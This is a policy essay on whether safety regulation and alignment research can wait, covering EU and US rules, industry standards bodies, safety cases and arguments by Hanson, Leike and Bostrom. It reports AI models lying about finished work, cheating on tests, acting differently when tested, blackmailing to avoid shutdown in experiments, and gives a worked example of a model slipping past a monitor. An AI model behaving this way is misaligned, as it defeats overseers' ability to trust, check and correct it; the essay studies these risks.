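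The deferral also has a lasting effect, because the duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they begin. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale unchanged without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

These duties concern product safety much more than alignment. The risks they address, according to the Regulation, are bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects women has a serious defect, but nobody worries that it will deceive its overseers to avoid correction. Even so, the standards are more than a year late, and a standard for alignment would have to cover properties much harder to measure than a hiring tool's accuracy.

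### What the Code of Practice fixes and what it leaves to companies

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts began drafting a Code of Practice in autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, two months late but before the legal duties it supports took effect that August.

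Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Loss of control brings the Code much closer to alignment than the high-risk duties are.

The Code is most specific about procedure. A developer must send a first report within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious security breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and, in many cases, have outsiders evaluate the model.

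The Code is much less specific about how much risk is too much. Each company defines its own risk levels by what a model can do, and decides what makes a risk acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the current model has not reached. This rule addresses the gap in Anthropic's old policy, since a company must describe the next level before its models get there. But two companies could both follow the Code while accepting very different chances of losing control of a model.

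Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act still requires developers that don't sign to assess and reduce serious risks, and to show the AI Office in some other way that they have done so. Signatories don't get the presumption of compliance that comes with following a finished standard.

The Code shows that a small group with a deadline can write usable requirements in under a year. But the experts had an easier job than the standards committee, because they could leave the hardest numbers unspecified.

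### The United States can block a model but has published no pass mark

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with "no established rules, protocol or playbook", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

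An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer therefore knows the government may stop a release but can't look up what would satisfy it. This gives the developer a reason to keep on good terms with officials, and perhaps to test more, but little guidance on what safeguard to build.

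The table shows who would decide what counts as safe under the main American measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides what counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, officially voluntary | The administration, case by case |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Mostly each developer, in its own safety framework |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | The state, if the legislature gives it the power |
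| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | A new federal regulator, but with no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | A new federal regulator, which must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A new federal regulator, with evaluators inside the companies |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how the three state laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage, but it sets no numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A large developer must publish its own framework for managing the risk, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable, which is an improvement over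 the voluntary policies, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little.

In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state be able to "cap" AI's improvement of itself, order emergency shutdowns and place independent monitors in AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. A cap could be precise, for instance by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to research. But the legislature would first have to choose the limit or appoint someone to choose it.

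Eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The table lists the three leading proposals for frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

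Legislatures normally leave technical detail to regulators, so this isn't necessarily a way of putting off the decision. A lot depends on whether developers can release models while the regulator is still writing the rules. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release an advanced model without approval. Unless the final text lets models through by default, developers would lose sales if the regulator were slow, so they would have a reason to help it finish, as Sweden's reactor owners did when they needed a waste plan. If a law lets releases continue in the meantime, developers lose nothing from the delay.

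Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the government's AI testing centre, thinks that on the current path there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

The White House's SI Force has set a much earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But those auditors also need a standard to audit against.

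### An industry body that lost its government overseer

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to supply the missing tests. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

Frontier developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States. Most of the testing body's board would be independent. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. But he didn't say who would decide whether the tests met that standard, or by when,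 so the promised move from voluntary to compulsory testing remained vague.

Fortune (2026) reported that the idea quickly won support from industry leaders, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They agreed less about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares three plans. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's proposal, suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA.

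A draft executive order to create a government standards body failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. Anthropic had been waiting for governments to act. The White House then told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

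The companies did respond. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

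The planned body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify auditors. It would also clarify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, which could make some of the vague ones concrete. But as of September, its founders had not said how it would enforce anything. They also had not decided whether it would run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members of the working group thought had too few resources. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part at first.

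Without a government overseer, the body resembles FINRA much less. The law requires nearly all American brokers to belong to FINRA, but a developer could presumably leave a voluntary body if it disliked a rule. Three large companies writing the rules could also make them expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Still, the companies know more about their models than any government does, and officials could accept, tighten or reject a draft standard from the companies.

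### What a testable requirement could look like

The simplest type of requirement ties a safeguard to a capability threshold. A hypothetical rule might be, "If a model completes half of a set of computer-security tasks that take an expert a week, its developer may not let it work unsupervised until the monitoring system has caught at least 990 of 1,000 sabotage attempts by an outside team." An outsider could check whether the model had reached the threshold and whether the monitoring system had passed the test. AI companies' safety frameworks contain less exact versions of such rules.

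But passing a test shows less than it may seem to. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in 3,300. A model that performed 10 million similar tasks a day could then fail about 3,000 times a day. That may be acceptable for small errors, but not for attempts to escape human control.

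Amodei wants to model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which expects the chance of a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be about one in a billion or less per flight hour. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how likely the failures are to combine. This works because engineers know what each part does. Researchers can't yet analyze a large AI model part by part like this, and no government has said what the equivalent of one in a billion would be for AI.

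A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it could combine different types of evidence. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer states a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for the weakest of these claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that a developer could use for advanced AI.

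| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Testers failed to bring out everything it can do |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would stop it | The model finds a gap that testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't | It behaves well only where it expects a check |
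| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers are mistaken or have the same flaws |

For example, a developer might argue that its control measures are enough because a model would need five separate acts to sabotage its research, and the monitor catches each act 60% of the time. If the chances are independent, all five acts would go unnoticed only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). A reviewer would challenge the assumption of independence. If the model finds one type of act that the monitor never notices, it can repeat that act five times, and the chance of going unnoticed rises from 1% to 100%. The reviewer could then ask for a test in which the attackers know how the monitor works.

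### Where researchers disagree and what they need

Researchers disagree about which of these arguments will hold up. The argument that a model is unable to cause harm gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic has already found that quick biology tests can no longer show that the risk is low. Some researchers therefore concentrate on control, which doesn't require knowing the model's goals. Others doubt that people can control a system much more capable than they are, and think that safety will eventually have to depend on the system being trustworthy.

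Trustworthiness is the closest to alignment and the hardest to test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that training reduced one OpenAI model's covert rule-breaking from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement. The model would have met a requirement of "below 1%" without anyone learning how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

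Critics of safety cases point out that the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A developer with a finished model and impatient investors could easily make the same assumption.

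To specify more, researchers need things that only companies and governments can provide. They need companies to give them access to models before release, the training process, and records of how the models behave inside the company. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Researchers also need time, because a 30-day review is long enough for automated tests but not for a laboratory trial that lasts months.

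Governments need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers may be able to estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping control this year, but whether the public should bear that risk is a political question. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, compulsory repairs and a "clear allocation of responsibilities". Without these, she warned, testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

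Regulators can choose a target for acceptable risk before anyone knows how to meet it, so that researchers know how precise their methods need to be. A government could reasonably reply that it can't set a target while nobody can measure the risk, but that only partly justifies waiting. The result is the same circular wait as in the three-player game.

### Would earlier rules have measured the wrong thing?

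Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends the decision to wait. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know exactly how these risks would appear or how to test for them. He argues that a law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the greatest dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, expecting the information they produced to improve later rules. By 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to require outside tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

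The AI Act gives this argument some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems by their intended use. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so after ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add a separate set of rules for them.

The argument is weaker for the Code of Practice, which in 2025 already named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, three of the four areas Amodei chose a year later. The Code did not make automated AI research a separate category, and Anthropic reached its threshold in that area in November 2026. So by 2025 experts could identify most of the important risks, but a list that nobody could amend would have left a serious gap.

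Numbers can also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while the threshold in California's law is 10^26. As training methods improve, models trained with fewer calculations can match older ones that were above these thresholds. A wrong measure does the most harm when it is hard to replace, but the Commission can change the European figure without a new law, and the standards bodies plan to address some comments on their fast-tracked drafts in the next edition.

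Waiting for clearer evidence also caused a problem in June 2026. American officials decided that Anthropic's models were too dangerous to leave on the market, but they had no procedure for declaring this and used export controls instead. If a law had been passed in 2024, it might have contained the wrong tests, but it could still have established who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and how a company can appeal. Those rules depend much less than the tests do on what the models turn out to be able to do.

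A weak rule can also cause delay. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have forestalled stronger regulation later. The July version of the FRONTIER Act carried a similar risk. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The version that Representative Lori Trahan released in November sets minimum standards instead, so if Congress chose the wrong measure, California could still require a better one.

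## When is it right to leave alignment work until later?

Amodei defended late regulation by arguing that people would understand the risks better by then. The same reasoning can justify leaving alignment research until later. People who argue for this usually accept that alignment matters but think the same effort will achieve more once researchers have better tools and more advanced systems to study. They see option value in waiting, as there was for the developer facing an unwritten requirement.

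### Hanson's argument for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the general case in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People understand a problem better once it has taken a concrete form.
2. Money saved today will pay for more work later.
3. Most problems show themselves while there is still time to deal with them.
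4. AI is probably no exception.
5. Therefore, most of the work on AI risk should wait.

Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war. They could have founded a field of nuclear safety, but they would have had nothing useful to study. In a later post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson added that knowing the details of a system has usually been the key to controlling it. He also worried that the public might learn to dismiss early warnings before the danger arrived.

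Hanson knew of one good reason to start alignment work early. If AI became overwhelmingly powerful all at once, people would have to act beforehand. If such a leap were equally likely in any year and two centuries away on average, the chance of it happening next year would be half a percent, which he called "pretty high". But he thought a sudden leap was unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

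In 2019 Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and much of his argument depends on that timeline. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century but only to $1.16 million in three years. A frontier developer's budget may grow much faster than that, but a researcher who works on something else this year can't do two years of alignment research next year.

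Hanson's first premise has held up better, but it now supports doing more alignment work. At least part of the problem has become visible in the way he wanted, because researchers can study real systems that lie, cheat on tests and, in experiments, blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He could still reply that developers may build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) quite differently from today's models.

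### Work that extra people can't speed up

Hanson's argument works best if people can move effort freely from one year to another, but some kinds of work don't allow this. Suppose a project needs eight person-years of work that a team can divide up, plus a series of experiments that takes two years because each depends on the last. A hundred researchers could finish the divisible part in about a month, but the experiments would still take two years.

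Training new researchers and negotiating standards also take time, however much money is available. AI can shorten some of these jobs by analysing results and designing the next experiment within minutes, but it can't cut a six-month trial to one week.

This matters more if the gap between useful and dangerous AI is short. The forum post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* warns that once human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligent AI "may not be far behind". If the gap lasted one year, researchers would have to start the two-year experiments at least a year before it began. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, strongly supports using AI for alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow. But he points out that even if AI did all the work, the time it had would still matter.

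### Leaving the research to AI

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and later joined Anthropic, defends AI-assisted research in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His argument has four main steps:

1. People don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well.
2. People can check the work of such a model, because alignment research is their own field.
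3. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, a model as good as they are could do so too.
4. Therefore, building and aligning that model is enough for people to do themselves.

Leike thinks this model is "in sight". By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the code for his team's research. In an informal poll, managers of Anthropic's alignment work said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies the tools made the remaining staff at least 11–33% more productive, which is a useful gain but far from enough to replace them.

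He also reports that fairly simple training methods made Anthropic's models behave much better during 2025. But he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He doesn't recommend stopping work in the meantime.

A later experiment supports part of his case. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery, to fix in small models. The agents had up to 48 hours to propose, test and improve training methods. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

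Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. On five of the ten problems, the models' scores for this fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These drops were too small for the experiment's check to reject the method.

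In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used the same type of audit to choose the training data, so the score may exaggerate the improvement.

All of these problems came with a way to measure success. The study's other version has a narrower, more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

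### Who checks the AI's research?

Relying on AI to do alignment research can be circular, because people would need good reason to think the AI was aligned before they could trust its conclusions without checking them. Leike avoids this at first by starting with a model whose work people can check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this may fail even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, make the following argument:

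1. Someone has to judge whether the next model is safe, using indirect evidence such as tests on weaker models.
2. People are unreliable at some of these judgements, and training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to them.
3. The mistakes that remain will therefore tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
4. Nobody can safely find these mistakes by releasing a powerful model to see what happens.
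5. Therefore, AI research could persuade careful people that a dangerous model is safe.

Current models already give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished them 29% of the time. Reviewers can easily catch this when they know a task is impossible, but they often won't know whether an open research question can be answered.

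The risk also accumulates if each model helps to judge whether its successor is safe. Suppose each judgement has a 95% chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are correct is then about 60% (0.95^10). Better methods could raise the 95%, but the developer would need some way to know that the judgements had become more reliable.

Leike suggests asking models to repeat important experiments many times, which would catch accidental errors but be less effective against a mistaken assumption that all the models share. He says his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear measures of success. But he thinks researchers can make much of alignment measurable, and that they spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require research taste. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many small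 judgements. For example, an AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for.

Capability research depends less on such judgements. A reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that a company can measure success in capability research by objective results such as revenue, and can usually recover from failure. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research, a concern Chen and colleagues share.

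It makes sense to leave more of the measurable work to AI, but the experiment gives much less reason to postpone working out how to judge the rest. Researchers can work on that now, for example by testing whether non-experts with AI help can correctly judge research when experts already know the answer.

### Bostrom's argument for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and argues:

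1. Without superintelligence, they will live another 40 years on average.
2. With aligned superintelligence, they could live another 1,400 years and have better lives.
3. Safety work makes a launch less dangerous, but people die while they wait for it.
4. Safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can test the real thing and use it to help them.
5. Therefore, developers should often reach that point quickly and then pause briefly.

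Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In his simplest model, launching now is better than never launching if the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is roughly 40. He then lets safety work reduce that risk over time. Suppose m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the remaining risk is:

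(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts below this level, the model recommends launching immediately. The table shows the waits that this formula gives.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

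Very fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can shorten it too, because waiting achieves little.

In the 80% case with 1% progress, the model's optimal launch still has a 69% chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that, and the result depends heavily on counting only the expected lifespans of existing people. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about distant years or value extra years less as their lives get longer, and these often lengthen the wait. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

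For alignment work, the fourth premise matters most. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower progress. This is plausible, but he assumes it rather than deriving it from the model. Even if he is right, a developer would need experienced researchers and good tests to make use of those first months, so some of the work has to come earlier.

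Competition could also end the pause too soon. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months, and Carlsmith notes that a developer that slows down alone has only as much time as its lead gives it.

Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could both hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does so first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country has reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but may prefer to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. In Tan's model, by contrast, the rival would deploy anyway, so holding back gains nothing.

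Bostrom also warns against pausing too early, because people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Or a government could keep postponing a launch, as Anna did with her task, though he thinks competition would probably prevent this.

### Ten units now or thirty later?

Suppose a developer can do ten units of alignment work now, or save its resources and do thirty units once AI is useful but not yet dangerous. AI tools will have doubled productivity by then, so the later work would achieve as much as sixty units today. But the developer will get to use that period only with probability p.

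Waiting is worth 60p on average and working now is worth 10, so waiting is better when p is above 10/60, or about 17%. If half of today's work turned out to address the wrong designs, working now would be worth only 5, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. If nobody could trust the AI tools, productivity would not double, and the threshold would rise to about 33%.

Even a threshold of 17% can be hard to meet, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developer notices the period in time, a 50% chance that its rivals then leave it time to work, and a 50% chance that its managers then release the resources. Multiplying these gives a p of only 15%.

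Some of the later work may also take longer than the period lasts.

| Share of later work that won't fit | What waiting achieves if the period is usable | Waiting is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 17% |
| 25% | 45 | 22% |
| 50% | 30 | 33% |
| 75% | 15 | 67% |

If more than five-sixths of the work won't fit into the later period, working now is better even if that period is certain to come. If the part that won't fit is essential, such as an experiment on which everything else depends, waiting achieves nothing, however likely the later period is.

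The calculation assumes that every unit of work is equally valuable, but the first safeguards probably matter more than the fiftieth. If the benefit grows with the square root of the work done, saving everything for later is better than doing all the work now only when p is above 41%. The developer can also split its resources. When p is 50%, the best option is to do two units now and save the rest, which gives an average benefit of 4.2, compared with 3.9 for saving everything and 3.2 for doing all the work now.

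### When is deferral a plan?

A deferral is planned if it has an owner who must do the work, a trigger for starting the work, reserved resources, and a fallback in case the work fails. It is open-ended if any of these is missing. For example, the promise "We will scale up our alignment work when the time comes" includes none of them.

A fictional Company X might write in its plan: "We will postpone full safety testing of AI that does research unsupervised until one of our models completes half of a fixed set of week-long research tasks. Our head of safety will then have 40 researchers and 30% of our computing power for six months. Unless an outside laboratory confirms within those six months that the model passes the safety tests, we will not let it work unsupervised."

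Hanson, Leike and Bostrom give reasons for deferral, but none offers a complete plan. Hanson would wait until concrete problems appear but doesn't say who must respond to them. Leike argues for using AI to do alignment research but sets no date and gives no fallback. Bostrom would base the timing of a launch on test results, but he acknowledges that nobody controls the timing and doesn't claim to offer a policy.

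A plan answers the objection that people will keep postponing the work or expect someone else to do it. It also answers Hanson's complaint about premature work, because X can prepare the researchers and computing power without guessing every detail of the future system. X can manage work that takes a fixed time by identifying it in advance and starting early enough. The plan also helps if the period between useful and dangerous AI is short, as long as the trigger works. But it can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been reached. Even people with inside information were unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for faster AI research by July 2026.

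X can reserve six months, but it can't stop a rival from releasing a stronger model in the second month. X might then abandon its fallback, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

A plan also doesn't solve the problem of checking AI's research. X can make its head of safety responsible for the decision, but that person still has to tell sound research from research that only looks sound. If X intends to leave most of its alignment work to AI, it needs a way to do this before the handover.

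## What gets the parties to stop waiting?

A company can plan its postponed safety work in detail and still abandon the plan when a rival pulls ahead. A remedy can end a waiting game only if it changes either what the parties expect of one another or what they lose by waiting. People have tried deadlines with penalties, commitments that take effect once enough others join, shared roadmaps, and first steps that others can copy.

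### A deadline with a penalty

*Collaborating* (2011), by the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner, models delay in teams whose members can't see how hard the others are working and don't know whether the project can succeed. Each member slacks because a colleague may finish the job. Members also put work off because a colleague's effort next month can replace their own effort today. The team works less as it loses hope, and larger teams take longer to succeed.

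A deadline that ends the project removes the later effort everyone was counting on. While the deadline is far away, the members work no harder than before, but as it approaches they work as hard as they can. Bonatti and Hörner found that deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

A fine can do something similar in the war of attrition. Suppose the safeguard is worth 100 to each of the two firms and costs 50 to produce, and a government will fine each firm 50 if neither has produced it within a year. On the last day, a firm that acts gains 50. A firm that waits gains 100 if its rival acts. If neither acts, each firm pays the fine and returns to a game worth 50, for a net gain of zero. In equilibrium, each firm acts that day with a probability of one half, so there is a 75% chance that at least one does. Including the chance that a firm acts earlier, the safeguard arrives within the year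 about 80% of the time, compared with 18% without the fine.

The fine works less well if the firms doubt the government will impose it on time. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government will postpone the deadline, as Congress did for automatic train braking, the chance of action on the last day falls from 75% to 56%.

The government could instead fine every firm that lacks its own safeguard, whatever its rival has done. If the fine exceeds the cost of the work, neither firm gains by waiting, but both may pay for something that only one needed to develop. They can avoid this by pooling their money, as Sweden's nuclear utilities did to pay for a single waste plan when the law could have kept new reactors idle.

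### A commitment that takes effect once enough others join

In the game where developers, researchers and governments each lose by moving alone, a player that doubts the others should wait. Now suppose each can sign a pledge that binds only when all three have signed. Signing then carries no risk of moving alone, and if all three sign, each gets a net payoff of 3. A player therefore has reason to sign however little it trusts the others.

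The pledges all take effect at the same moment, so nobody has to go first. If each party instead promised to act only after another had acted, everyone could end up waiting.

Climate treaties use such thresholds. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect the next year. The Paris Agreement met a similar threshold within a year, but it lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it.

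A high threshold gives the last few parties a lot of bargaining power, while a low one lets outsiders benefit without sharing the burden. In a race for capability, those outsiders could also overtake the companies that signed.

### A shared roadmap

Making a computer chip takes hundreds of steps and equipment from many suppliers, and a better machine for one step is of little use if the others can't keep up. From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry published a roadmap of what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when. An international version followed and continued until 2016. Chip makers, suppliers and university researchers wrote it, looking about fifteen years ahead. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

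A company that made lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, could see what its customers would need and that the suppliers of light-sensitive chemicals were working towards the same date. The makers of materials and presses for printed electronics had no such assurance.

A roadmap doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. The chip industry's roadmap had made it obvious that the industry needed lithography with extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer patterns. But chip makers began using it in mass production only around 2019, more than a decade later than they had hoped. The machines were so expensive to develop that three customers helped to pay, which took a contract. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to give the Dutch supplier ASML 1.38 billion euros for research, and they also bought shares in it.

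Alignment would be harder to divide up than chip development, because chip makers agreed on how to measure progress, for example by how many transistors fit on a chip, and had customers for each improvement. An alignment roadmap would probably contain many red entries, such as a safety test that a model can't recognise as a test, or a reliable way to check research done by AI. The roadmap could still help by giving each entry an owner and a date, which the field currently lacks.

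### A first step that others can copy

In the volunteer's dilemma, once one party acts, the others don't have to. Some safety measures are different because every company has to adopt them for itself. The first company to adopt such a measure can show that the measure is affordable and make it awkward for others to refuse.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

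This account comes from an executive whose company benefits from the theory, but the mechanism is plausible for cheap measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly like Anthropic's within months. The mechanism is less plausible for expensive measures, since appealing to recruits may not make up for lost sales.

Amodei admits that a company influences others more when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He thinks the safety standard at the "top" is far too low to justify this.

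### The 2026 calls to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. One version has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

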